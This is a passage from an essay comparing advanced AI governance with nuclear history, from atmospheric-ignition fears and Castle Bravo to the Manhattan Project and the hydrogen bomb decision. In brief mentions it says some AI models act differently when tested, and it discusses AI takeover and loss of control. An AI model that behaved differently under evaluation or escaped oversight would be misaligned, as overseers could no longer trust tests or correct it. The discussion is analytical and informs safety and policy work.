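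Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to the third premise. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. A highly capable model without a bank account, a network connection or permission to run code can do very little, and people decide which of these to give it. Engineers can already limit complicated systems by granting each program only the permissions it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that cut it off when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by models as one more engineering problem.

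They also expect adoption to be slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to rearrange buildings and working practices around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, companies will try it first where mistakes do little harm and will learn what it does wrong before they trust it with anything dangerous.

In a guide published in September 2025, the two clarified that "normal" didn't mean trivial or predictable. That November, they wrote a joint article in Asterisk with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being one if such a system arrived and people deployed it within the next decade. So they disagree largely about how soon that will happen, and less about whether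 a superintelligence would be an ordinary tool.

Events since then have made their timetable less plausible. AI may well spread slowly through hospitals and law firms, but AI companies, where a loss of control would matter most, have adopted their own models very quickly. The plan to learn from minor mistakes also depends on a system behaving the same way when the stakes rise, which is doubtful if it can tell a test from real use.

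Their practical advice is still good, because limited permissions and monitoring would help against an agent with bad aims as well as a merely clumsy one. An agent has to gain power before it can use it, and the argument from Loosemore to Christiano sometimes leaves out how that would happen.

### Tools, persons and responsibility

Pope Leo XIV objects on moral grounds to treating machines as agents. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his address to scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, he said that AI's future is not predetermined. He argued that because humans develop AI, they have a responsibility to guide and change its applications, and to refuse them when necessary. He insisted that machines are tools, not persons, and that they have no body and do not experience joy or pain. Granting them rights or legal personality, he said, could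 obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity" (the English wording in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

Loosemore and the Pope are mostly talking about different things, though their claims sound directly contradictory. Loosemore's argument is about what a machine does, while the Pope's is about what it is and who should answer for it. A dog isn't a legal person, and it has its own aims and sometimes ignores its owner, but courts in many countries make the owner pay when it bites someone. Similarly, a legislator could hold AI companies fully responsible for their systems and still worry that the companies can't control them.

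The Pope seems to share some of that worry. He said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. The Future of Life Institute helped organise the meeting, and its chairman, Max Tegmark, has long warned about losing control of AI.

His warning is a useful check on how people talk about AI agents. A company whose agent damaged another firm's computers would find it convenient to say the agent had gone rogue, even though its own staff had trained the agent, given it access and decided how closely to watch it. But being responsible for a system doesn't guarantee control over it, and if a superintelligence did take over, knowing which executives were to blame would not help anyone stop it.

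### Igniting the atmosphere

Nuclear scientists have in a few cases feared, or found, that a device would do something its makers didn't intend. In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers compared the singularity with one of these cases. He wrote that people in 2050 may laugh at worries about the singularity, as they laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who thought the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, but that perhaps they won't.

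In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Ord (2022) examines the episode as a case of scientists managing a potential existential risk.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, since the reaction can spread only if gains exceed losses. Even with assumptions that exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses, losses were always at least 1.6 times gains, so the fire would die out. The ratio fell that low only at temperatures far beyond the reach of the bombs of the day. The three physicists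 still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago part of the bomb project, and wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The figure is suspect, since Bethe later insisted that probability had never come into it because ignition was impossible. Christiano's 10 percent estimate for a takeover in the coming year is more than 30,000 times higher than Compton's reported limit, although a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

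As with superintelligence, the danger of igniting the atmosphere would have fallen on everyone, whichever government held the bomb, and there would have been no second attempt. But nitrogen follows fixed laws and doesn't react to being studied, so physicists could put an upper limit on its behaviour with a few pages of mathematics. Nobody has an equation that gives a safety factor for an AI system, and a capable enough system could behave differently because people were examining it.

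### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen points out that the excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation, including Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The number of deaths it caused is still disputed.

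The designers mistakenly expected only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb's fuel, lithium-6, to contribute much to the explosion. But very fast neutrons can also split the other kind, lithium-7, producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. More than half the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord observes that the weapons scientists had made two major thermonuclear calculations, one about the atmosphere and one about this bomb, and had got only one right.

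Castle Bravo is good evidence that very able people can misjudge a powerful device they designed, and that a single overlooked process can more than double its effect. It is weaker evidence about machines with their own aims. The bomb exploded when and where its makers chose, and the explosion ended by itself. The bomb didn't hide the lithium reaction from them or try to stop them from correcting the error, and they used what they learned about lithium-7 in later bombs.

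## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Castle Bravo is one of many nuclear episodes that people use to think about AI. They have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

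Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. That record is a reason to think people could restrain AI too, if AI closely resembles nuclear weapons. Both the hopeful and the gloomy lessons of the nuclear age are weaker evidence about AI if the resemblance is loose.

### What 43 studies take from the nuclear record

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and followed up the reference lists. She kept studies that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear record. She excluded any that did not examine a nuclear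 case or theory, and any that made no recommendations for AI.

She sorts the studies into four areas:

- *Early development and governance.* These studies cover the years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at international control. A common lesson is that a shock can briefly make radical proposals respectable.
- *International security.* Researchers borrow ideas such as deterrence to analyse rivalry between the United States and China. Most of them don't call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon.
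- *International institutions and agreements.* Many studies consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and most stress how badly a straight copy would fit.
- *Domestic safety regulation.* The models here are mostly nuclear power stations and other risky industries. One proposal would make developers demonstrate that a risk is below a set limit, as nuclear operators must. Another borrows from nuclear liability law, which makes the operator pay for an accident but caps the bill and requires insurance.

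Hatz finds the domestic studies the most optimistic, and they also have the least to do with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power station is a commercial product with a private owner and a regulator, so it resembles an AI model more than a warhead does.

Her main conclusion is that people can learn from the nuclear record even where AI differs from it. They can find in it a vocabulary for strategic problems, warnings about policies that failed or would not transfer, and precedents for ambitious proposals. For example, IAEA inspectors can account for uranium because it is a physical material that somebody has to store and move. Nobody can account for copies of a computer file in the same way, so studying why the IAEA succeeds also shows what an AI agency would lack.

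That is convincing, though Hatz reviewed only researchers who had chosen to study nuclear cases, so she was likely to find that they had learned something from them. A precedent for an ambitious proposal also isn't evidence that the proposal would work. Governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in 1946 but failed to agree on it.

### Likenesses and differences

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | What follows for governance |
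| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | A large war could kill hundreds of millions | Possibly as bad or worse, but no mass deaths so far | Governments must act on forecasts or wait for a disaster |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, though better algorithms reduce the number needed | Controls on inputs buy time but weaken as methods improve |
| Builders | Governments | Mostly private companies | Licensing, audits and liability at home matter as much as treaties |
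| Weapon or general-purpose technology | A weapon, alongside a civilian industry that uses the same physics | One model can do office work, research and harm | A complete ban is very costly, so rules should target harmful uses or the most capable models |
| Visibility | Large plants, and test explosions that distant instruments can detect | Large data centres, but copies of a model leave little trace | Inspectors can watch training more easily than copying or use |
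| Speed of change | A 1945 design is still deadly | New models supersede old ones within months | Fixed technical limits soon go out of date |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad after Hiroshima | Experts disagree | Shared tests and accident reports may have to come before a strict treaty |

Some of these contrasts are less sharp than they look. Nuclear technology also changed quickly at first. The Castle Bravo bomb, tested less than nine years after Hiroshima, was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped there. Private companies also did much of the work on the bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the Manhattan Project's plutonium, but the government owned the reactors and decided how to use the plutonium. Who owns a technology is a political decision, so legislators could change this difference between AI and the bomb.

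After Hiroshima, most people agreed that the atomic bomb was terrible, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 23 years later. A similar delay after an AI disaster could easily be too long.

The table leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence would have aims of its own, which no bomb or reactor has.

### The case against the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in the AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and the most important political use of fission is still the bomb.

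They also argue that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own.

Their most original objection is that getting even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still alarm neighbouring countries, but few generals would worry about a rival's 2023 chatbot. Non-proliferation aims to stop countries from getting a first weapon, and AI may have no equally obvious threshold.

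Horowitz and Kahn would rather improve existing bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI's value more like that of nuclear weapons, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. That concession matters more now than in June 2025, because superintelligence looks closer. Their argument is strong for the AI that most businesses use, but much weaker for the systems that worry people most.

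In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) stress how widely AI development has spread. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Once a company releases a model openly, it can't recall it, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards with further training. They also see no line in AI like the one between peaceful and military nuclear work. For example, a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

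They draw the line between civilian and military nuclear technology too firmly. An enrichment plant can serve either purpose, and a country that has reached 5 percent uranium-235 has done most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Governments largely created the line through inspections and supply contracts, so its absence from AI today doesn't prove that nobody could draw one. The count of 51 models is also misleading, because only two or three organisations were at the front by 2026.

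Klyman and Piliero propose restricting what states do with AI, since nobody can contain the technology itself. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach in their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which let both navies keep their ships but restrained dangerous manoeuvres and required warnings. Governments could likewise warn each other about AI accidents or the start of a large training run. Another of their precedents, the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, is less encouraging, because within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

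### Industrialisation as the model

In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up the comparison in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* because of a dispute over who should control AI. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that people like Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company.

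Patel accepts the reasoning about bombs but thinks AI is more like industrialisation. A bomb does one thing, whereas industrialisation changed every part of the economy. It also produced terrible weapons, including poison gas, bombers and eventually nuclear weapons. Free societies restricted those weapons without giving the state command of every factory. He would therefore ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and limit what governments may do with it. He estimates that AI could already monitor all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, and that the cost is falling tenfold annually.

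Patel also rejects Thompson's picture of a single builder, because the Pentagon could have bought from one of Anthropic's competitors. He says he would change his mind if one organisation gained an insurmountable lead and could use it to take over the world. He agrees that such an organisation should not be a private company.

His history slightly understates government control of industry. Democracies took command of factories in wartime, and the US government stopped civilian car production in 1942. But when President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Industrialisation is a good precedent for keeping government power under law, but it doesn't show that governments can leave a strategic industry alone in an emergency.

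### What the defenders say

Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Foreign Policy* that people should compare AI with nuclear weapons instead of defaulting to the Industrial Revolution or electrification. He bases the comparison on brinkmanship, inadequate institutions and the need for coordination. Most of the objections about chips and software don't affect that argument, because two governments can frighten each other into recklessness whatever the technology is made of.

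Another reply is that industrialisation was hardly a safe precedent. An Atlantic Council article notes that it eventually led to mass warfare and two world wars, and that AI is moving much faster. Banning particular weapons after they appeared also took a long time. Armies used poison gas on a large scale from 1915, governments banned its use in war in 1925, and a treaty requiring them to destroy their stocks opened for signature only in 1993. Patel's approach would have to work far more quickly for AI.

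Gibbons criticises much of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons but accepts one parallel. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. She thinks this parallel is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Unlike a launch, though, a release would cause harm through what users later did with the model.

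The journalist Derek Thompson suggested in an interview that the nuclear comparison holds only for the parts of AI that resemble nuclear weapons. That is a sensible guide to policy, but those parts are hard to separate from the rest in practice. A company can block dangerous requests from ordinary customers, but anyone who steals the model weights gets a single file that can help with both spreadsheets and weapons. The comparison fits best while a dangerous model is still inside one of a few well-guarded laboratories, and very badly once anyone can download it.

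### Electricity, biotechnology and cryptography

Suppose a company trains a model that finds serious software flaws far better than any person can. Someone who thinks of AI as similar to nuclear weapons would lock up the model's weights, approve only a handful of users and forbid exports.

Someone who compares AI to electricity would want every business to have the model soon. Governments made electricity safer with wiring codes and appliance standards, and they didn't try to restrict who could understand it. On this view, the greater danger is falling behind. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the Carnegie Council that nations rose and fell according to how quickly they industrialised. But regulators learned how to make electricity safe after many small accidents, such as a faulty lamp burning down a house. A flaw in widely used software could shut down thousands of hospitals at once.

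One lesson from biotechnology is to test before release. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and biologists handle dangerous germs in sealed laboratories. Klyman and Piliero want AI companies to carry out similar risk assessments in secure facilities. Unlike medicines, however, some AI models act differently when they are being tested, which weakens the comparison.

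Cryptographers assume that their methods will become known, so they design codes that stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key, and they publish the designs so that others can find mistakes. A company following their example would tell software makers about the flaws first and expect rivals to have a similar model soon. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner recommends a strategy of this kind, in which people use "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread, to prepare for it. This should work well for software, which engineers can often patch in days. It would work less well against a new virus, because nobody can protect eight billion people that fast.

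Each of the four comparisons draws attention to a different question about the model: how much damage one user could do, whether testers can trust their results, how soon others will catch up, and how quickly defenders can respond. People can investigate these questions directly, and the answers would be a better guide than any of the comparisons.

### Reasoning from one case

The nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can say how often a world with nuclear weapons would turn out as this one did. A single case can still disprove a claim that something always happens, or show that something is possible. According to Asterisk, US defense secretary Robert McNamara expected in the 1960s that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Of these, only China and Israel had them by that year, so not every country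 able to build a decisive weapon will do so. The 1963 agreement to limit nuclear tests shows that even bitter rivals can agree on some restraint.

It is hard to judge from a single history how likely something is. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the chance of use had been 5 percent every year, independently of other years, the chance of 81 years without use would be 0.95⁸¹, or less than 2 percent, so a constant risk that high is hard to believe. At 1 percent a year, the chance would be about 44 percent, and at 0.1 percent, about 92 percent. The record is compatible with either of these annual risks, although one is ten times the other. The absence of nuclear use may therefore reflect luck rather than humanity's ability to handle a dangerous technology.

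The reasons a nuclear control worked are a better guide to AI than the fact that it worked. Uranium inspections have been possible partly because enrichment plants are few, large and expensive. The data centres for the biggest training runs are also large and expensive, so the same reasoning plausibly applies to training. It doesn't apply to a finished model, which fits on a few disks, and it could stop applying to training if better algorithms made small data centres sufficient.

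The choice of comparison often decides an argument before anyone has examined the causes. Gruber (2026) quotes Ben Thompson's conclusion that only two outcomes were possible: Anthropic accepted a subservient position, or the government destroyed the company or removed Amodei. Those look like the only options if Anthropic has built something like a bomb, but if it has built something like a factory, the dispute is over a contract and the Pentagon can buy from another company. Gruber himself objects that the discussion had left out Congress, which could write rules for both sides.

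People who accept the comparison can still draw different lessons from it. The commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project took the original as a model, while an article in Common Dreams treats it as a warning, because the scientists set out to build a bomb to beat Germany and kept going after the German threat had largely subsided.

One remedy is to restate the argument without the comparison to nuclear weapons. Thompson's argument then becomes that a government won't tolerate a private company with overwhelming military power. Patel agrees with that. The two disagree about whether any AI company will have such power, which depends largely on how far the leading laboratory gets ahead of the others. People can measure that lead.

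## Whether the atomic bomb was inevitable once fission was known

Technological determinists point out that the atomic bomb appeared less than seven years after scientists first understood fission. Their opponents answer that it appeared so soon only because particular people pushed for it during the Second World War. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the episode "something of a natural experiment", because the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had nuclear programmes during the war. Only the American programme, which the British joined, produced a bomb before the fighting ended. Different choices could have changed whether the bomb existed, when it arrived or who had it first, but the evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

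### From fission to a feasible weapon

Enrico Fermi's team in Rome began splitting uranium atoms in 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence. If Fermi had understood his results, governments could have had the idea of a bomb more than four years earlier. The Americans took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working weapon. At that pace, a discovery in 1934 would have led to a bomb by about 1941, although governments at peace would probably have moved more slowly.

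Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was hard to miss. Before 1939 only Leo Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it. When news of fission spread that January, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility within about a week. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. Removing any one scientist would hardly have changed this part of the story.

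It was much less clear whether a bomb was practical. A lump of uranium explodes only above a certain size, its *critical mass*, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller lump before they split other atoms. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated the critical mass at 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons, both too heavy for any aircraft of the time to carry.

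Early in 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had fled the Nazis and were working in Birmingham, asked what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235 if the chain reaction ran on fast neutrons. Most physicists had been thinking about slow neutrons, which split nuclei more readily, but a slow-neutron bomb would heat up and blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at "a pound or two". This was far too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, though that was more than it needed. But their estimate was close enough to show that an aircraft could drop such a bomb.

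The Americans overlooked the fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them about it. Soviet physicists worked it out for themselves, so the idea didn't depend on Frisch and Peierls in Britain. Without those two, though, the Americans might have started serious work on a bomb a year or more later. Frisch explained that he had spoken up because the idea was reasonably obvious and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

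Their memorandum led to a British committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was possible and could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee estimated that an enrichment plant would cost about $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb eventually cost more than 40 times as much. The low estimate probably brought the bomb forward, because an accurate one might well have persuaded the British and American governments to leave it until after the war.

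### The American commitment

After reading Einstein's letter in October 1939, Roosevelt set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist. The programme spent only about $15 million over the next three years. When the MAUD report arrived, Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody had replied. He won over Ernest Lawrence, one of America's most influential physicists, who pressed for a much larger effort.

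Ord presents Oliphant's visit as a turning point and lists Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research office, among those who held the programme back. Historians usually give Bush more credit. He had already heard the main British conclusions from other people, and on 9 October he took them to Roosevelt, who approved a larger effort two months before Pearl Harbor. Without Oliphant, the Americans would probably have made the same decision weeks or months later.

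Even a difference of a few months could have affected what happened in 1945, because the first test came only a month before Japan announced its surrender. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States could have finished the bomb during the war without British help. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called British assistance "helpful but not vital", yet he also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

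Full-scale work began when Groves took over in September 1942. By Ord's figures, the programme spent $1.83 billion by the end of the war, or about 0.75 percent of one year's national output. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 percent of output, and in June of that year the project employed about 125,000 people. The total was cheap for a country at war, equal to nine days of military spending. In peacetime it would have been a large expense, about a fifth of federal spending in 1939. Groves cared more about time than money. He pursued two kinds of bomb and several ways of enriching uranium at once, and the United States dropped one bomb of each kind, three days apart.

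### Germany's choice in 1942

The German army had sponsored nuclear research since 1939. By July 1940 German physicists knew that a reactor could make a new element suitable for a bomb. By April 1942 their experimental reactor in Leipzig was producing more neutrons than they put into it, about three months before the Americans did the same. But the army had decided over the winter that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and was giving up the project. In June Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer. By Speer's account, the physicists asked for so little money that he stopped expecting a weapon, and the work continued as modest research on reactors.

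The historian Mark Walker argues that German officials reasonably judged that building a bomb was too big a job to finish in time. Few historians accept the later claim that the physicists held back for moral reasons. A simple miscalculation doesn't explain the decision either. A German army report of February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of explosive, which was about right. The estimate also counts against Ord's view that the Germans probably never considered a fast-neutron bomb.

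Ord believes Germany had the industrial strength to build a bomb, because it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. That comparison is doubtful, since Michael Neufeld, a leading historian of the rocket, put its cost at about half a billion dollars, roughly a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost. Ord's emphasis on Germany's shortage of scientists is better supported. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel prizes left Germany soon after Hitler took power, and several of the exiles worked on the Allied bomb.

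If Speer had ordered an all-out effort in June 1942, a German programme that kept pace with the American one would have finished in mid-1945, after Germany surrendered in May. The Americans took three years from a similar point, with more money, more scientists and no bombs falling on their factories. So the 1942 choice probably made no difference to who got the bomb first, though an equally large effort from 1940 might have. It did mean the Allies spent three years racing an opponent who had dropped out. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have done nothing.

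### Carrying on without a German rival

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he left around Christmas. Four decades later, he also recalled Groves saying over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

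Rotblat's departure didn't noticeably slow the project, but a mass walkout might have. According to Ord, the plutonium bomb probably wouldn't have been ready in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The uranium bomb was much simpler, and by the end of the war the enrichment plants were making enough enriched uranium for one bomb every two months. So by 1945, only the president could realistically have stopped the project.

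*In Any Light*, a study of the later hydrogen bomb debate by Galison and Bernstein (1989), notes that virtually no scientist had challenged the atomic bomb's development before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed using it on Japan. The money already spent also became an argument for continuing. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. This is an example of what the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum.

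If Truman had shelved the bomb in May 1945, the United States would still have had the production plants and nearly finished weapons. The Soviet Union had a small programme and good spies, but it would have lacked Hiroshima's proof that a bomb worked. It might have tested its own bomb some years later than 1949, but it is hard to believe that it would never have done so.

### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a harder test of the determinists' claim, because the United States was between wars and some of the people who understood the weapon best asked the government not to build it.

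After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the fuel ignited, they wrote, only the size of bomb that a plane or ship could carry would limit the explosion. All eight members present hoped that the world could avoid developing it.

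Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide", that the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs if the Soviets used a Super against it, and that the country could set an example by refusing to build one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge, which would need no inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

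The eight were not against nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee urged the commission to work harder on atomic bombs for the battlefield. Their views on the Super had also changed repeatedly, so the expert advice a president received could depend on the year he asked. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again in 1947 and opposed it again in October 1949. Teller, the most consistent of the leading scientists, always supported it.

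McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman appointed three officials to advise him, but the military chiefs had persuaded him before the three reported. The officials met him for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice.

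At that point nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Teller's original design used a fission bomb to heat the fuel, but calculations in 1950 showed that the fuel would probably lose heat too fast to keep burning. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with a design in which radiation from a fission bomb squeezes a separate store of fuel before the blast can scatter it. In the denser fuel, nuclei collide often enough to sustain the reaction. Oppenheimer called the idea "technically sweet" and dropped his opposition. The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons.

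The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and one based on the same principle as the American design in November 1955. Britain, France and China followed. By the dates in Ord's table, all five countries went from their first atomic bomb to their first hydrogen bomb in less than a decade: seven years for the United States, four to six for the Soviet Union, five for Britain, eight for France and three for China.

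*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* draws the gloomy lesson that any weapon that can be built apparently will be. The hydrogen bomb fits that rule, but Teller's 10-gigaton bomb and the radioactive "death dust" of the 1940s don't. Governments gave up both, probably because neither added much to the weapons they already had.

### Was there a missed opportunity?

Bundy thinks there may have been a chance to prevent the hydrogen bomb. He argues that Truman could have offered the Soviet Union a ban on hydrogen bomb tests instead of either racing ahead or giving up the weapon alone. Nobody could be confident that a design worked without a full test, and other countries could detect a test from a distance. Both countries could have continued theoretical work, so neither would have started from nothing if the other broke the agreement. But the offer had to come before the first successful test,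 because afterwards at least one side would have the weapon.

Waiting would also have been fairly safe. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, compared the American and Soviet tests in detail. According to Bundy, York concluded that the Americans could have waited until the first Soviet hydrogen test and still caught up in time. They would meanwhile have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviets.

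Nobody put this option to Truman. Bundy blames secrecy, the narrowness of the officials' work and the personal hostility between the two camps. Fermi and Rabi kept quiet outside the committee, as its rules required, while a senator who wanted the bomb sent the president a 5,000-word brief.

Bush tried again in 1952. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he proposed on 6 May that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. He saw this partly as a way to find out whether the Soviets kept their word. He took the proposal to the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who thought the programme had too much technical success and political support behind it to stop. Barton Bernstein, the historian who wrote *In Any Light* with Peter Galison, returned to this attempt in another 1989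 article, "Crossing the Rubicon", to consider whether it was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. The case for trying was arguably better in 1952 than in 1949, because the Americans had a promising design and a clear lead, so a few months' delay would have done them little harm.

The main objection is that Stalin would have refused or cheated. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, well before Truman's decision. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead either way. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed. He thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he had, because no president could have survived politically if he had held back alone and the Soviets had then tested a hydrogen bomb.

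Sakharov's evidence is strong against the majority's plan to set an example but weaker against a conditional test ban, under which the United States would have resumed work as soon as it detected a Soviet test. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test, so a year's delay would have put the offer before new leaders. But those leaders allowed the Soviet test that August, so a lasting agreement looks unlikely.

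The 1952 American test may have helped the Soviets. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that the fallout could have revealed that the fuel had burned under strong compression, which was the essential secret. The British learned the same thing from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But Sakharov recalled that when his colleagues collected fresh snow to look for traces of the American explosion, a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. If he was right, the Soviets found the design largely by themselves.

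A serious offer would probably have failed or delayed the hydrogen bomb by only a few years. But it had some chance of doing better and had little downside, so failing even to consider it was a mistake.

### Whether, when and who

Once scientists understood fission, somebody was very likely to build an atomic bomb as long as great powers remained rivals. Five of them had started programmes by 1941, and later builders could do it more cheaply. A country in less of a hurry could have built the plutonium bomb alone. The plutonium plant, the Los Alamos laboratory and general research together made up about 28 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, or roughly 0.2 percent of a year's American output. Ord notes that small teams after the war developed centrifuges that enriched uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods, using engineering that already existed. To prevent the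 bomb, the powers would have needed a working agreement before any of them had built it.

The date depended much more on circumstances, above all on the war. Historians have no agreed figure for how many years the war brought the bomb forward, but Britain's peacetime programme gives a rough idea. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, nearly six years later, even though it knew that a bomb worked and had scientists who had helped to make one. In a peaceful world, the first bomb might have arrived in the early 1950s if a government had committed itself in about 1945, or in the early 1960s if none had done so before 1955. An estimate of five to fifteen years is therefore reasonable, but most of that range comes from guessing when a government would have decided to pay for a bomb.

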